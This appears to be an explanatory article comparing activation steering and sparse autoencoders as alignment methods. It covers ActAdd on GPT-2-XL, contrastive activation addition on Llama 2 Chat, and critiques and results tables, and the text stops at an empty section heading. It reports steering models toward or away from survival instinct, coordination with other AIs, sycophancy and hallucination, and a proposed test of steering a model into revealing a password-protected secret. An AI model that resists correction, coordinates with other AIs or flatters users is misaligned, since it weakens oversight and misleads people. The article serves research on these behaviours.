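# Activation steering and sparse autoencoders: two ways of scaling an alignment research idea

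## Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and the question of how to scale an idea

Activation steering and sparse autoencoders are two methods for working on the internal state of a language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Activation steering changes what a model writes by adding a chosen list of numbers to its internal state while it runs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that splits the internal state into many separate parts, in the hope that people can tell what each part stands for. Both came to prominence in 2023 in alignment research, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, and both depend on the same conjecture about how language models store information. Steering then spread through small teams working on models that anyone could download, while the companies Anthropic, OpenAI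 and Google DeepMind did most of the work of making sparse autoencoders large. Comparing the two methods is a useful, if imperfect, way to study what to do with an exploratory result that looks promising.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then processes each token's list by itself. Current models have from 12 to more than 100 layers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a given token at a given layer. This list is a vector, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension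 for each number.

Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the existing activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added, the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. A researcher who adds her own vector at the tenth layer is therefore doing the same kind of thing as the layers.

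This suggests that adding vectors could work, but doesn't guarantee it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note on a Columbia University site, points out that every layer after the tenth processes the altered stream non-linearly, so simple addition can't predict the effect on the final output. Evidence that adding vectors works has to come from experiments, not from the transformer's architecture.

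The reason to try it is the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input showing the Matterhorn, which would produce an activation far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" itself. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises an activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present.

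*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for and against the idea that models represent concepts as directions. The idea gained support in 2013 from work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". But GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Later results for transformers are also mixed. Researchers have found directions for many concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but they have also found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is therefore false for at least some models. The weak version, that some concepts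 are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover.

One experiment in the survey shows that whether a model's representation looks linear can depend heavily on the choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on move records from the board game Othello and used a linear method to read the colour of each piece from its activations. The method was 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black from white. When they instead tested whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the pieces linearly, but relative to the player about to move, a description the researchers had not thought of first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

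Sparse autoencoders depend on the hypothesis much more than steering does. Steering requires only that the concept being steered behave roughly like a direction, while a sparse autoencoder is supposed to account for the whole activation in terms of such directions.

### Adding a vector

The steering operation is a single line:

h' = h + c·v

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector, and c is a number that sets the strength. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, so the old behaviour returns as soon as one stops adding the vector.

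*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) obtains v from a contrast pair, two prompts that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the activations at the chosen layer and subtracts one from the other. This takes only two prompts and no training, but the researcher has to find a good layer and a good value of c by trial. A common refinement uses many examples and takes the difference-in-means, which is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it.

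A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that a residual stream had only two dimensions, and that the model used three directions in it, each of length 1:

- affection: (1, 0)
- hostility: (−0.6, 0.8)
- weddings: (−0.6, −0.8)

Suppose also that the prompt "I hate you because" produces the activation h = (−1.2, 1.6), which is twice the hostility direction. The researcher runs the model on "Love" and gets (1, 0), runs it on "Hate" and gets (−0.6, 0.8), and subtracts to obtain v = (1.6, −0.8). With c = 2,

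h' = (−1.2, 1.6) + 2·(1.6, −0.8) = (2, 0),

which is twice the affection direction, and the later layers continue from there. With c = 1 the result is (0.4, 0.8), an equal mixture of affection and hostility. With c = 3 it is (3.6, −0.8), well outside anything that the prompts produced. In a real model, too large a value of c tends to produce garbled text.

### Training a dictionary

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder doesn't name any concepts in advance. The method addresses the problem that single neurons make poor units of meaning, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. The toy model does this crudely, with three concepts in two dimensions. Older statistical methods such as principal component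 analysis can't recover this arrangement, because they never return more directions than there are dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder can, since its dictionary may have as many entries, or features, as the researcher can afford. It has two steps and a training objective, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out in essentially this form:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

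decoder: ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ·‖dᵢ‖

The encoder turns the activation h into a list f with one number per feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most features can be exactly off. The decoder multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction dᵢ, a column of the matrix W_dec, and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The two b terms are offsets that don't depend on h. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the loss small over many activations. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features. The coefficient λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

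Suppose that training has found the three directions listed above, and that each row of the encoder copies one of them, with the offsets at zero. (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, start their encoders from such a copy before training.) Multiplying the encoder by the toy activation h = (−1.2, 1.6) gives −1.2 for affection, 2 for hostility and −0.56 for weddings. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2·(−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction from one active feature. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

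The penalty singles out this answer. The list (1.2, 3, 1), with all three features on, rebuilds h just as exactly, but its total is 5.2 and its loss is 0.52. Without the penalty, both lists would have the same loss, and training would not favor the one that a person can read.

The half-steered activation (0.4, 0.8) contains affection and hostility at strength 1 each. The same encoder gives 0.4 for both, and the decoder returns (0.16, 0.32), less than half the original. This happens because the two directions point partly against each other, so each concept lowers the encoder's value for the other. Superposition works only if few concepts are active at once and their directions are close to perpendicular, which is far easier to arrange in thousands of dimensions than in two. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, had about 34 million features, of which fewer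 than 300 were active on an average token.

The penalty above rewards the network for understating the strength of features as well as for switching them off. Lieberum and colleagues instead penalise the number of active features and let each feature switch on only above its own threshold. Another design keeps the K strongest features and zeroes the rest. In practice, every design leaves some error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the real activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

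### Naming the concept first, or last

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a network. Researchers can propose a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart and then ask what each part does. Steering takes the first approach and sparse autoencoders take the second, which explains most of the practical differences between them.

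A researcher knows what a steering vector is meant to represent because she chose the property before writing the prompts. The features of a sparse autoencoder are directions identified only by number, so a person, or increasingly another language model, has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guess at a description and check it. In return, the dictionary of features may include some that nobody thought to look for, though it may also lack the one the researcher wants. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, found that dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas dictionaries trained on chat transcripts did.

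Lieberum and colleagues remark that sparse autoencoders, unlike steering vectors, can be very expensive and difficult to train, but a lab trains each dictionary only once. If the lab spends s on making a steering vector, F on training a dictionary, and l on finding and checking the feature for a given concept, then the dictionary is cheaper only beyond F/(s − l) concepts, and never if l is at least s. If F is 1,000 times s and l is half of s, the break-even point is 2,000 concepts. Somebody who wants to change one behaviour therefore has little reason to train a dictionary, though it may be the only option for surveying a model for unknown problems.

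Both methods also have to beat their baselines, the simpler or more usual methods that a new one must outperform to be worth using. For changing behaviour, the simplest baseline is a prompt that asks the model for what one wants. Another is finetuning, which means training the model further on examples. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of finetuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA uses W + B·A and trains only B and A, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. This reduces the number of trained values from nearly 17 million to 65,536.

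The usual baseline for detecting a concept is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, and reports the concept as present if the result is above zero. The direction w comes from labelled examples, so a probe, like a steering vector, can find only what somebody has already defined. It also shows only that the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the model's output, and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They recommend trying probes on out-of-distribution data, meaning examples that differ in kind from those used to fit the probe. To test whether an activation affects the output, researchers can use steering or other interventions, changing the activation and checking whether the output changes too.

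### Many small teams or one large group

There are arguments both for having many small teams take up a promising exploratory result and for having one well-funded group scale it. The case for small teams is that they try more variants, check one another's claims, and haven't staked a large budget on the answer. But some questions take more resources than they have. Templeton and colleagues recall that after their first success, on a one-layer model, a major concern was that the method might not work at reasonable cost on large models. Only someone with a large model and a great deal of computing power could find out. A large company has both, but it also keeps some information secret: the same paper withholds the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and leaves the units off certain plots. Outsiders also can't rerun an experiment on a model they don't have.

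Neither route was a pure example of its type. Independent researchers and people from small organisations wrote most of the paper by Turner and colleagues, but one of its seven authors worked at Anthropic. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that several other groups had already trained sparse autoencoders.

A harder problem for the comparison is that the methods were not randomly assigned to the routes. Small teams could afford steering but not large dictionaries, so a difference in results may come from the method and have little to do with who scaled it. Splitting success into five measures helps somewhat, because the method and the route need not affect all five in the same way.

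Speed is the time from the first public result to a working version on a model that people use, and to the first serious test by outsiders. The evidence is publication and release dates, which are mostly easy to get.

Rigor is how hard researchers tried to show that the method fails. Sharkey and colleagues require fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks not chosen to favor the method, and in 2025 they found that such comparisons were still uncommon. Out-of-distribution tests, replications and published negative results are evidence of rigor, but a few striking examples chosen by a method's inventors count for very little.

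Scaling an idea takes computing power (measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations), storage, staff time and labelling work. It matters whether these resources are needed once or with every use. Companies seldom publish staff time, so figures for the total resources used in large projects are usually too low.

Uptake means use by people other than the originators, as seen in follow-up papers, downloads, software tools and mentions in system cards, which are developers' reports on their models' capabilities and safety tests. It is a poor guide to whether a method works. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial fraction of the work they reviewed uses the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

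Safety benefit is the most important measure and the one with the least evidence. The strongest evidence would be a case in which a method exposed or removed a dangerous fault that a baseline would have missed, and the developer acted on the finding. Finding a feature that responds to deception is much weaker evidence. Templeton and colleagues found several such features but warn against reading much into their existence, since a model that never lies could still represent lying.

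## The 2023 forum post on steering GPT-2-XL

Alex Turner and his collaborators, who made activation steering popular, first tried it on a small network of 3.7 million parameters that had learned to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the network's activations as it ran, the mouse behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding a second vector, made from mazes with and without an extended path to the top-right corner, drew the mouse to that corner. Both vectors worked in mazes other than the ones they came from, and the team could apply both at once. Oddly, adding the cheese vector did little, and so did subtracting the top-right vector.

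Turner had a theoretical reason to expect something similar in language models. Shard theory, a conjecture he favoured, holds that a trained network has many goals, each triggered by certain situations, rather than a single overall goal. If so, the active goal depends on the network's current activations, and changing them could switch goals without retraining. The team turned to GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the paper that later grew out of the work, Turner and colleagues wrote that several of the most striking results came within Turner's first hour of using the technique.

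In May 2023, before there was any paper, the team posted its results on a public forum for alignment research, with code and notebooks that readers could run. The opening example used the prompt "I hate you because", which GPT-2-XL continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After the team added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team said it had picked this example from 30 attempts and most of the others from three.

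### The algorithm

The method's name is ActAdd, short for activation addition. The user chooses a contrast pair, a layer and the strength c, and the procedure then has four steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single token for "Love" but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" gets one space.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations that enter the chosen layer.
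3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" ones, which gives one steering vector for each token position, and multiply by c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the chosen layer, add the scaled vectors to the activations of the first few tokens, and let the model carry on.

Every GPT-2 prompt begins with the same start marker, whose activation can't depend on the words after it, so the subtraction gives zero at that position. In "I hate you because", the vectors therefore alter only the activations for "I" and "hate". The effect reaches the rest of the text because later layers mix in information from earlier tokens.

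The post illustrates the arithmetic by treating each activation as a single number, though in GPT-2-XL it is 1,600 numbers. In this example, running the model on " wedding" gives activations just before layer 6 of −10 for the start marker and 36 for the word. Steering the prompt "I love dogs" then means adding −10 to the activation of its start marker and 36 to that of "I". With c = 2, the additions are −20 and 72. The start marker changes too because this simplified version subtracts no second prompt.

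The vector's position matters a lot. When the team added the wedding vector at the end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", four of the five most likely next words were related to weddings, including "party" and "ceremony", and none of those four made sense after "said". A reader noticed that all four would make sense after "wedding", so the model was apparently continuing from the injected word instead of the one in the prompt. Adding the vector at the front left the model enough later tokens to recover.

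### The wedding result

The best-known result for ActAdd comes from the same prompt. Turner and colleagues used "weddings" and a single space as the contrast pair, set c to 1, and generated 200 continuations for each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers. Steering worked best at the sixth layer, where over 90% of continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

This shows that the method can work very well, but the result covers only one topic and one prompt, at the layer that turned out best. A broader test in the later version of the paper gave smaller effects. Turner and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of a range of topics and had another language model judge whether they were on topic. With c = 2, steering raised the share judged on topic by 5–25 percentage points.

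The evidence that steering does no harm also comes from different settings. The team measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a given text, on sentences about weddings and about the shipping industry. Adding the wedding vector anywhere before layer 9 made GPT-2-XL noticeably worse at predicting the shipping sentences. Adding it at layers 10–17 improved predictions of the wedding sentences and did not affect predictions of the shipping sentences. The 90% figure therefore comes from a layer where the vector damages predictions of unrelated text, and steering is weaker at the layers where it does not.

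Other checks in the post were more reassuring. At the strength the team used, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to. Random vectors of the same size left the text about as coherent as before and didn't make it angry, so the effect came from the vector's direction, not just its size, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

The comparison with prompting was much weaker. The team put the word "weddings" in front of each test sentence and compared the effect with that of the vector at layer 16. Perplexity on wedding sentences fell by about the same amount, to 0.875 of its normal value with the vector and 0.890 with the prompt. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity at 0.994 of normal, while the prompt raised it to 1.132. This is decent evidence that adding a vector differs from inserting a word, but almost no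 evidence about whether steering beats prompting. As the team remarked, nobody who wanted text about weddings would write such a prompt.

### What was new

The post made a narrow claim to novelty. It acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, but claimed to be the first to do so without machine optimization, a training procedure that adjusts the vector step by step until the output is right. It also coined the term "activation engineering" for methods that steer a model by changing its activations.

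Their closest predecessors were Subramani and colleagues, who had published on "steering vectors" in 2022. They started from a random vector and optimized it until GPT-2-small (117 million parameters) produced a particular sentence whenever they added the vector. They could also change the sentiment of a text by adding and subtracting such vectors, but they had to optimize each new one separately. In 2023 Hernandez and colleagues used optimized vectors to edit facts in a larger model. The subtraction was older, at least for images. In 2016 White subtracted the average internal representation of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones, and used the resulting "smile vector" to make generated faces smile.

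Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, Inference-Time Intervention, at about the same time. They trained linear probes to find which attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) had different activations for true and false statements. They then shifted those heads' activations in the truthful direction each time the model produced a token. This takes dozens to hundreds of labelled examples, according to Turner and colleagues, whereas ActAdd can work with two prompts. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a wider set of techniques for deriving steering vectors.

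Some readers thought even the narrow claim overstated the difference. One of them, posting as Dan H, wanted a proper comparison with task arithmetic, a method from Ilharco and colleagues that adds and subtracts the differences between a model's weights before and after finetuning. Another critic saw all of this work as variations on one idea, and thought it mattered little whether researchers modified weights or activations. The critic also saw little difference between finding the direction by averaging and finding it by training, since a simple average is roughly one step of training.

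The authors had a good reply that ActAdd takes less compute, since it requires only a few runs of the model while task arithmetic requires finetuning. But this doesn't show that ActAdd works as well, and a third commenter agreed that a reviewer could sensibly demand a test of the two methods on, say, reducing toxic text. The results tables in the later paper compare ActAdd with several rivals, but not with task arithmetic.

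### Review by comment section

Publishing on a forum quickly brought useful scrutiny. The authors had stated that adding "Love" works better when one also subtracts "Hate". One reader tested this by comparing pairs of outputs without knowing which method had produced each. He rated "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair 12 times, and preferred each for coherence 13 times. Turner replied that the evidence for subtraction had come from other prompts early in the project, and that he had no experiment to cite. One small self-test settles little, but the authors had no comparable test to offer for subtraction, even though it became part of the algorithm.

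Readers also took up the failures listed in the post. The team had searched for about an hour without finding a vector that would make the model speak French. A commenter wrote a series of sentences that begin in English and switch to French at successive points, turned them into activation additions, and got GPT-2-small to drift into something like French. The output was mostly gibberish, but the small model wrote gibberish even when prompted in French. Turner then tried the 56 additions on GPT-2-XL and suspected that together they were overwriting the model's activations more than steering them. He found the approach promising but concluded that nobody had yet shown a model switching to French and continuing to make sense.

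One early commenter called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment to date. By 25 May the same commenter had changed their mind and ranked reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chat models on people's ratings, above it. Another commenter reported that a reading group at DeepMind had just discussed the work and that people there were confused about why it wasn't on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers normally post preprints. Turner replied that an arXiv version was on its way, with help from a new co-author, Gavin Leech.

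### The paper and its shrinking claims

The preprint, *Activation Addition*, followed in August 2023. In a forum summary, *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, Turner and colleagues described "surprisingly broad control" over a model's output, with no damage to its performance on unrelated tokens. In an October 2024 revision of the paper, they claimed better results than any published method at making text less toxic and at turning negative film reviews positive.

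The second claim rested on an uneven comparison. ActAdd succeeded on 66.9% of the negative reviews and PreADD, the best competing method, on 62.4%, but ActAdd was run on LLaMA-3 and PreADD on OPT, an older model. When the authors ran ActAdd on OPT as well, it succeeded on 56.4%, less than PreADD.

The version prepared for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, drops the claim to the state of the art. In it, Turner and colleagues write that ActAdd had at first seemed to be the best method for detoxification and for one kind of sentiment steering, but that stronger methods had since come out and standardised tests didn't confirm the result. They tested toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts, and on posts from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board. They applied the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the rival methods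 adjust the probabilities of the next word rather than the activations. In the table, "disfluency" measures how improbable the output is according to another run of a language model, and lower numbers are better throughout.

| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Disfluency | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
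| SelfDebias | 0.123 | 18.2 | 0.299 | 22.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 16.2 | 0.269 | 20.5 |
| PreADD | 0.099 | 16.7 | 0.234 | 19.3 |
| Language Model Arithmetic (LMA) | 0.104 | 15.8 | 0.232 | 17.9 |
| LMA with a classifier | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

On the standard prompts, ActAdd did reasonably well at reducing toxicity, with a 20% reduction against 29% for the best method, but it had the worst disfluency in the table. On /pol/ it came last of the six methods, reducing toxicity by 6% against 37% for the best, and it made the text about two and a half times as disfluent as unsteered text. Later, stronger methods explain only part of this result, because PreADD, which was well ahead on /pol/, dates from July 2023, a month before the ActAdd preprint.

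Sentiment steering went somewhat better. ActAdd turned positive reviews negative 39.5% of the time and negative reviews positive 34.9% of the time, while the best method reached 47.1% and 45.9%. Prompting the model achieved only 26.5% and 24.6%, so ActAdd beat the baseline that matters most to an ordinary user. But ActAdd raised disfluency from 17 or 18 without steering to about 29, while prompting hardly changed it.

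The authors' wording changed along with the numbers. In the abstract, "without damaging the model's performance" became "sometimes preserving performance on off-target tasks". The description of ActAdd changed from "lightweight and effective" to "lightweight and sometimes effective". One of the reassuring results still held. On nearly 30,000 factual questions from a standard benchmark, steering had a negligible effect on answers in areas unrelated to the vector. The authors hadn't examined its effect on reasoning.

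The authors deserve credit for these corrections but were slow to make them. The version that dropped the state-of-the-art claim appeared at least 17 months after the forum post. By then, other researchers had been building on the idea for over a year.

The method's possible uses for safety remained speculative throughout. In the post, the authors thought it might offer anything from minor stylistic edits to a quick way to change a model's alignment. Turner also described a harder test, suggested by a colleague, in which researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless it receives a password, then find a vector that makes it reveal the secret in many different situations. He gave a competent team a 65% chance of being able to do this within eight months. The later paper's experiments, on topics, toxicity, sentiment and factual recall, fall far short of that test.

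### People, hours and equipment

Turner, Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini produced the forum post with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund. Steering vectors require very little computation. The team needed little equipment, listing a single workstation graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and found most of their contrast pairs in minutes. Readers could repeat the examples in browser notebooks, although the GPT-2-XL notebook required a paid account.

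Labour was the larger cost. Leech's website lists 190 hours of his own work on the preprint, without explaining what they cover. That is nearly five full working weeks for one of the eventual seven authors. He turned the post into a paper by writing the main text, formalising the algorithm, designing new experiments and reviewing the literature. The total for the whole team is unknown but must be much higher. Finding the effect took about an hour, and most of the effort went into describing it properly and testing how well it worked.

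The October 2024 version lists the authors' affiliations. Thiergart is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. Leech is at the University of Bristol, Mini is at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Udell is independent. Juan Vazquez, who joined for the later experiments, is at Arb Research. Two authors are at large AI companies: MacDiarmid at Anthropic and Turner, who had the idea, at DeepMind. These affiliations date from well after the post, so they don't show that either company funded the original work.

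Outsiders could build on the work if they had a model whose activations they could read and change. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't allow this, so outsiders had to use open models. There was still plenty to try with those. For example, the team hadn't averaged its vectors over many contrast pairs to remove the quirks of any single pair. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, did this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024).

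## Contrastive activation addition and the tests of its reliability

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) replaces ActAdd's single contrast pair with an average over many. Rimsky and colleagues built each pair from a multiple-choice question with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour they wanted to steer. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the last token, the letter of the chosen answer. The researchers recorded the activation at that letter, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences:

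v = (1/N) · Σᵢ [a(pᵢ, c⁺ᵢ) − a(pᵢ, c⁻ᵢ)]

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is a question, c⁺ᵢ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, c⁻ᵢ is the other letter, and a is the activation at the chosen layer.

To see why averaging might help, suppose each difference has three parts. The first is a direction b for the behaviour, the same for every question. The second comes from the letters, and points one way if the behaviour's answer is A and the opposite way if it is B. The third is random noise. If the behaviour's answer is A as often as B, the second part cancels. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of pairs averaged, so 400 pairs shrink it to a twentieth of its size in a single pair, leaving b. But in a real model b may vary between questions, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

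Unlike ActAdd, CAA leaves the user's prompt alone and adds c·v, at one layer, to every token that comes after it.

### Results on Llama 2 Chat

Rimsky and colleagues tested CAA on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open chat model. They chose seven behaviours: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and coordination with other AIs. The datasets for five of these behaviours came from test questions that Anthropic had published. The team generated those for refusal and hallucination with GPT-4.

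The vectors worked best around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The team chose these layers using the same 50 test questions per behaviour that it used to measure the reported effects, so those effects are probably somewhat overstated.

The table gives the probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, with c at −1, 0 and 1. In the last two columns, the model had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to show the behaviour.

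| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | System prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
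| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For six behaviours, adding the vector raised the probability by 0.08 to 0.28. The exception was sycophancy, which fell whether the team added or subtracted the vector. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that CAA consistently steers all the behaviours. Steering alone beat the system prompt alone on four behaviours and lost on three, so the stronger result is that combining them beat the prompt alone on five. Rimsky and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have done better.

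They also checked whether steering made the model less capable, using 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, with each question cut down to two options. The unsteered model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and steering moved this to between 0.57 and 0.65. Guessing scores about 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 loses nearly half of the model's margin over guessing, though the team considered the effect insignificant. The two largest losses came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which a developer would want to do.

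The comparison with finetuning used the smaller model's free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated for how much of the behaviour they showed. On these ratings, finetuning alone increased the behaviour more than steering alone for five of the seven behaviours, and reduced it more for four. Steering could still push a finetuned model further in both directions on three behaviours. Steering took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while finetuning took ten minutes on two. The team had not tuned its finetuning settings, so steering might have added less to a better finetuned model.

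### The dispute over sycophancy

Alex Turner made a bolder claim in the post that announced the work. He wrote that a sycophancy vector worked better than finetuning at making the model more or less sycophantic, and that using both techniques had a larger effect than using either alone. He had predicted this combined effect despite some scepticism. For this test the team finetuned only layer 15 of the smaller model, and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, judged what share of the answers were sycophantic.

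| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not finetuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Finetuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The top row clearly shows stacking, with the vector raising sycophancy from 12.5% to 32.5%. But few people want a more sycophantic model, and a commenter pointed out that once finetuning had almost removed sycophancy, subtracting the vector had no measurable further effect. The commenter thought this proved the sceptic right. Turner replied that he had predicted stacking, not that steering would outperform finetuning. Both methods had brought sycophancy to nearly zero on these questions, leaving no room for a further reduction, so the data didn't falsify his prediction. He offered to run the test on a harder dataset.

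Turner's reply is correct, but if the test couldn't have shown stacking, it also didn't support the claim that developers could combine the two methods to reduce sycophancy.

The results in the published paper are inconclusive. The team finetuned the whole model, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Finetuning against sycophancy left the average score unchanged at 0.58, while subtracting the vector reduced it to 0.26. Doing both gave 0.42, which is worse than steering alone. Surprisingly, finetuning *towards* sycophancy reduced the score to zero. Rimsky and colleagues conclude that finetuning on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to free-form answers, but steering did. They may be right, but all of these scores are at the very bottom of a ten-point scale.

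Readers also objected to the comparison with prompting. The post had used a few example answers as prompts, and the non-sycophantic examples seemed, if anything, to make the larger model more sycophantic. A team member agreed the criticism was fair and added that the instruction used throughout had asked the model to be "honest", which may have confused the comparison further. The published paper compares CAA with system prompts written for each behaviour.

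### From six authors to a standard method

CAA came from a small team of six, three of whom gave Anthropic as their affiliation: Nina Rimsky (who now publishes as Nina Panickssery), Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger. The others were at Harvard, the University of Göttingen and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to Alex Turner's post, Rimsky had the idea of using a dataset of contrast pairs and ran most of the experiments, under Hubinger's supervision in the MATS training programme. Turner supervised two of the others there.

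The preprint appeared in December 2023, with code that anyone could reuse under the MIT licence. Rimsky and colleagues published the paper in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in August 2024.

Other groups took up CAA quickly. Tan, Chanin and colleagues chose to study it in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) partly because it was already popular. In November 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* treated CAA as an established technique that needed fixing. It argues that CAA adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present, so the strength c doesn't fully determine how the model behaves.

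In May 2025, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke released *Dialz*, a Cardiff University toolkit for building contrast pairs and applying steering vectors (this Turner is Liam, not Alex). *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two more open libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, but notes that neither yet handles models that must be split across several processors. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied the original method and refusal data to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (August 2026) still built its steering vector from a difference of averages and cited the CAA paper for this method.

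Turner took the technique to Google DeepMind, where his first project was to try it on large internal models. He wrote in the post that he expected it to work as well on frontier models, and later added the note "I was wrong!"

### Inputs that steer the wrong way

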